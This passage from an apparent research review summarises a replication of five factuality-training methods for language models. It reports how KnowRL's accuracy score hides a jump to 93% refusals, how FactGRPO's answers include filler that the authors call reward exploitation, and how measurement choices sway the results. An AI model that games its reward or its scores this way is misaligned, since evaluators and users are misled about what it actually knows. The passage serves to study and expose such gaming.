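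The re-run of FactAlign's training failed, but it left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in. Huang and Chen had already found that F1@100 falls from 61.7 to 61.3 without those data. The failure is therefore consistent with their ablation and is only weak evidence about the complete method.

In the re-run, FLAME's factual gain was about half the published size, and helpfulness fell, contrary to the published claim. The trained model won only 37.7% of comparisons. Adjusting for length raised this to 38.6%, so shorter answers don't explain the loss. Much of the loss appeared before any training on precision pairs. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers to fact-seeking prompts lowered the win rate from 26.1% to 19.3%, whereas it had slightly raised the rate in the published results.

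This may be a fault of the re-run. The original reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues had the fine-tuned model grade its own answers. They also left some of the original fine-tuning data out of this stage and used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. They say they can't separate these causes with a single run. The result is still a warning to anyone outside the original team who wants to use FLAME, because they would have to make similar substitutions.

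### Refusals that disappear from the score

KnowRL's published accuracy on SimpleQA counts only the questions the model answered. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions, accuracy by this measure rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after, which matches or slightly exceeds the published result. But the refusal rate also rose, from 10.2% to 93.0%. The starting model answered about 449 questions and got nine right, while the trained model answered about 35 and got two right.

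The model stopped giving the other seven correct answers, but it also stopped giving more than 400 wrong ones, so few readers would mind the loss. Under the reward's rule, this is a large improvement. The published score is misleading because it looks like a gain in knowledge, when a model could have earned it by refusing at random and getting lucky on two questions.

Ren and colleagues report refusals in the current version of their paper. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so correct answers stayed at just under 2%. This shift is much smaller than the one measured in the re-run of the released model.

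Training under this reward is also unstable. KnowRL normally begins with a "cold start", in which the model imitates worked examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is ten times as high in the released code as in the paper. The table shows the share of refusals during training.

| Learning rate and cold start | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
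| As in the paper, with cold start | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| As in the paper, without cold start | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| As in the code, with cold start | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| As in the code, without cold start | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The cold start probably helps by making refusals rare. On 300 test questions, it cut the refusal rate from 22.7% to 3.7%. Online training can reinforce only what the model writes, and with small updates the model rarely refuses, so training is stable but the reward for refusals has almost no effect. This does not explain how the released model came to refuse 93% of questions, since nobody outside the original team knows exactly how it was trained.

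Two other studies from 2026 found the same sensitivity. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, which trained models to answer with the help of a search tool, a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusals when training had no cold start. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A model with two billion parameters never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a Qwen model with four billion parameters abstained on only 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the same training had little effect because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

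### One model, five kinds of training

For the shared tests, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with adapters, which add a small number of new weights and leave the original ones fixed. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 *TruthfulQA* questions by comparing each with a reference answer. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and refusals.

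| Training | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA refused | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

FactGRPO and FAITH had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA, but FactGRPO gave about 21 additional wrong answers for each additional correct one, and FAITH gave about 53. FLAME gave two fewer correct answers and 37 fewer wrong ones. Under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, that is an improvement at almost any threshold, even though FLAME's accuracy fell.

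VeriScore checked the long answers. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. The last two columns count a supported claim only if a language model also judged it relevant to the request.

| Training | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
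| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

FAITH had the highest precision of all, but its biographies were about three words long and contained an average of 0.6 claims. Its recall was 1.9%. Ranking these models by precision would therefore favor one that provides very little information.

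FAITH's fine-tuning examples are quiz questions with short reference answers, and after fine-tuning the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3. The average was still 3 after PPO, so the reward did not cause this brevity. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality. But the FAITH paper defines its task as giving short answers to factual questions, so the result mainly shows what happens when someone applies the method outside that task.

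Apart from FAITH's gain in precision, the only statistically significant improvement over the untrained model was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@20 for relevant claims in biographies. On 248 general fact-seeking prompts, no method improved significantly on any long-form measure. KnowRL's biographies were significantly less precise than the untrained model's, and this loss, too, was already present after fine-tuning.

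### Filler in two fifths of the answers

The methods that wrote long answers each included at least one filler claim in between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies. Amatya and colleagues see FactGRPO's filler as the model exploiting its reward.

The reward gives credit for filler, as the biography of Diego Suarez illustrated, but this short training run did not clearly make filler more common. Filler claims, counted as all supported claims minus the relevant ones, averaged about 1.1 per biography for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. On the general prompts, the averages were 4.4 and 4.0. FactGRPO also had the lowest share of biographies with filler, 36%, among the methods that answered at length.

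The relevance term made no measurable difference either. The filtered F1@20 for biographies was 35.7 without it and 34.3 with the full reward. The judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time, so the term contributed roughly 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

### How much the yardstick matters

Some measurement choices changed the scores more than any of the five methods did. Leaving FAITH aside, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general prompts. The drop may be larger on the general prompts because it is harder to say what belongs in an answer to them than in a biography.

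When K is the median number of claims among the models compared, F1@K depends heavily on which models are included. For biographies, K was 5 in a group that included five variants of FAITH, which gave very short answers, and 29 when a single model was scored by itself. The untrained model's score for the same biographies was 44.2 with K = 5 and 33.1 with K = 29.

The choice of K matters less for comparisons between models than for the scores themselves. Over that range of K, the lead of FactGRPO's early run over the untrained model stayed between 1.6 and 3.2 points. But small leads can still gain or lose significance as K changes. The one significant gain in F1@K at K = 20 was no longer significant at K = 23, the median when the final FactGRPO run is included in the group.

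The source of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. A researcher who had used only Wikipedia, as FActScore does, would have reported that FactGRPO works modestly well.

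The automatic steps are noisy too. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Replacing GPT-4o with an open judge model changed up to a third of the grades on *TruthfulQA*, though FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model. Results can also depend heavily on how answers without claims are scored. FAITH's precision on the general prompts is 10.1% if they count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out.

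### Two people and 300 claims

To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the five trained models and the untrained one. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged for support. VeriScore gave the same label on 84% of the claims where they agreed.

VeriScore tends to underestimate precision, because it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of the claims would be supported rather than 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of each kind of label and the rates leave out claims on which the two people disagreed. The error rates suggest that a reward based on VeriScore would penalize a model for many claims that the evidence supports.

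The relevance filter has a similar bias. The two people agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore an upper limit, and up to half of the claims counted as filler may have been relevant.

### A small test of large claims

The shared tests could have detected a gain as large as the one Chen and colleagues reported, which was 21 points in the precision of biographies. The tests could detect differences as small as 1.7 points in F1@20. However, Amatya and colleagues did not give each method a full chance. They trained each one only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and they used small adapters, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained all the model's weights.

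FactGRPO was at the greatest disadvantage of the five methods. It got 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, on two or three processors instead of 40. Its average reward rose from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, far less than it varied from batch to batch. Because the model barely raised its reward, the run can't show whether the reward is a good one. Amatya and colleagues describe the run as a test of a tenth of the budget, not of the method, and before they looked at the results they expected a much smaller gain than the published one.

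FLAME trains a model on its own answers to fact-seeking prompts, but the re-run trained the shared model, Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that Llama 2 70B had written. Amatya and colleagues then scored the results with FLAME's own reward, and the trained model scored lower per thousand words than the untrained one.

Online or preference training changed very little for any method with a separate fine-tuning stage. It moved accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO was already guessing readily on SimpleQA, and FAITH was already writing three-word biographies, before that training began. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little. Because the runs were so short, it seems safer to conclude that fine-tuning examples can do a lot of damage before a reward has any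 effect.

They wrote to all five research groups about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH group had replied by publication. It supplied missing data for the model that corrects answers and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

The re-run did not include Binary RAR or CURE, Liu and Wang's method, which subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. In *Only Say What You Know*, outside researchers promoting their own method also tested Binary RAR and the reward of Chen and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reward of Chen and colleagues raised F1@K by between 4 and 10 points on all five benchmarks, much better than its result in the re-run. With the same reward, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each improved on three benchmarks and got worse on the other two. Llama had to learn step-by-step reasoning from examples before this training, which may explain some of its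 gain.
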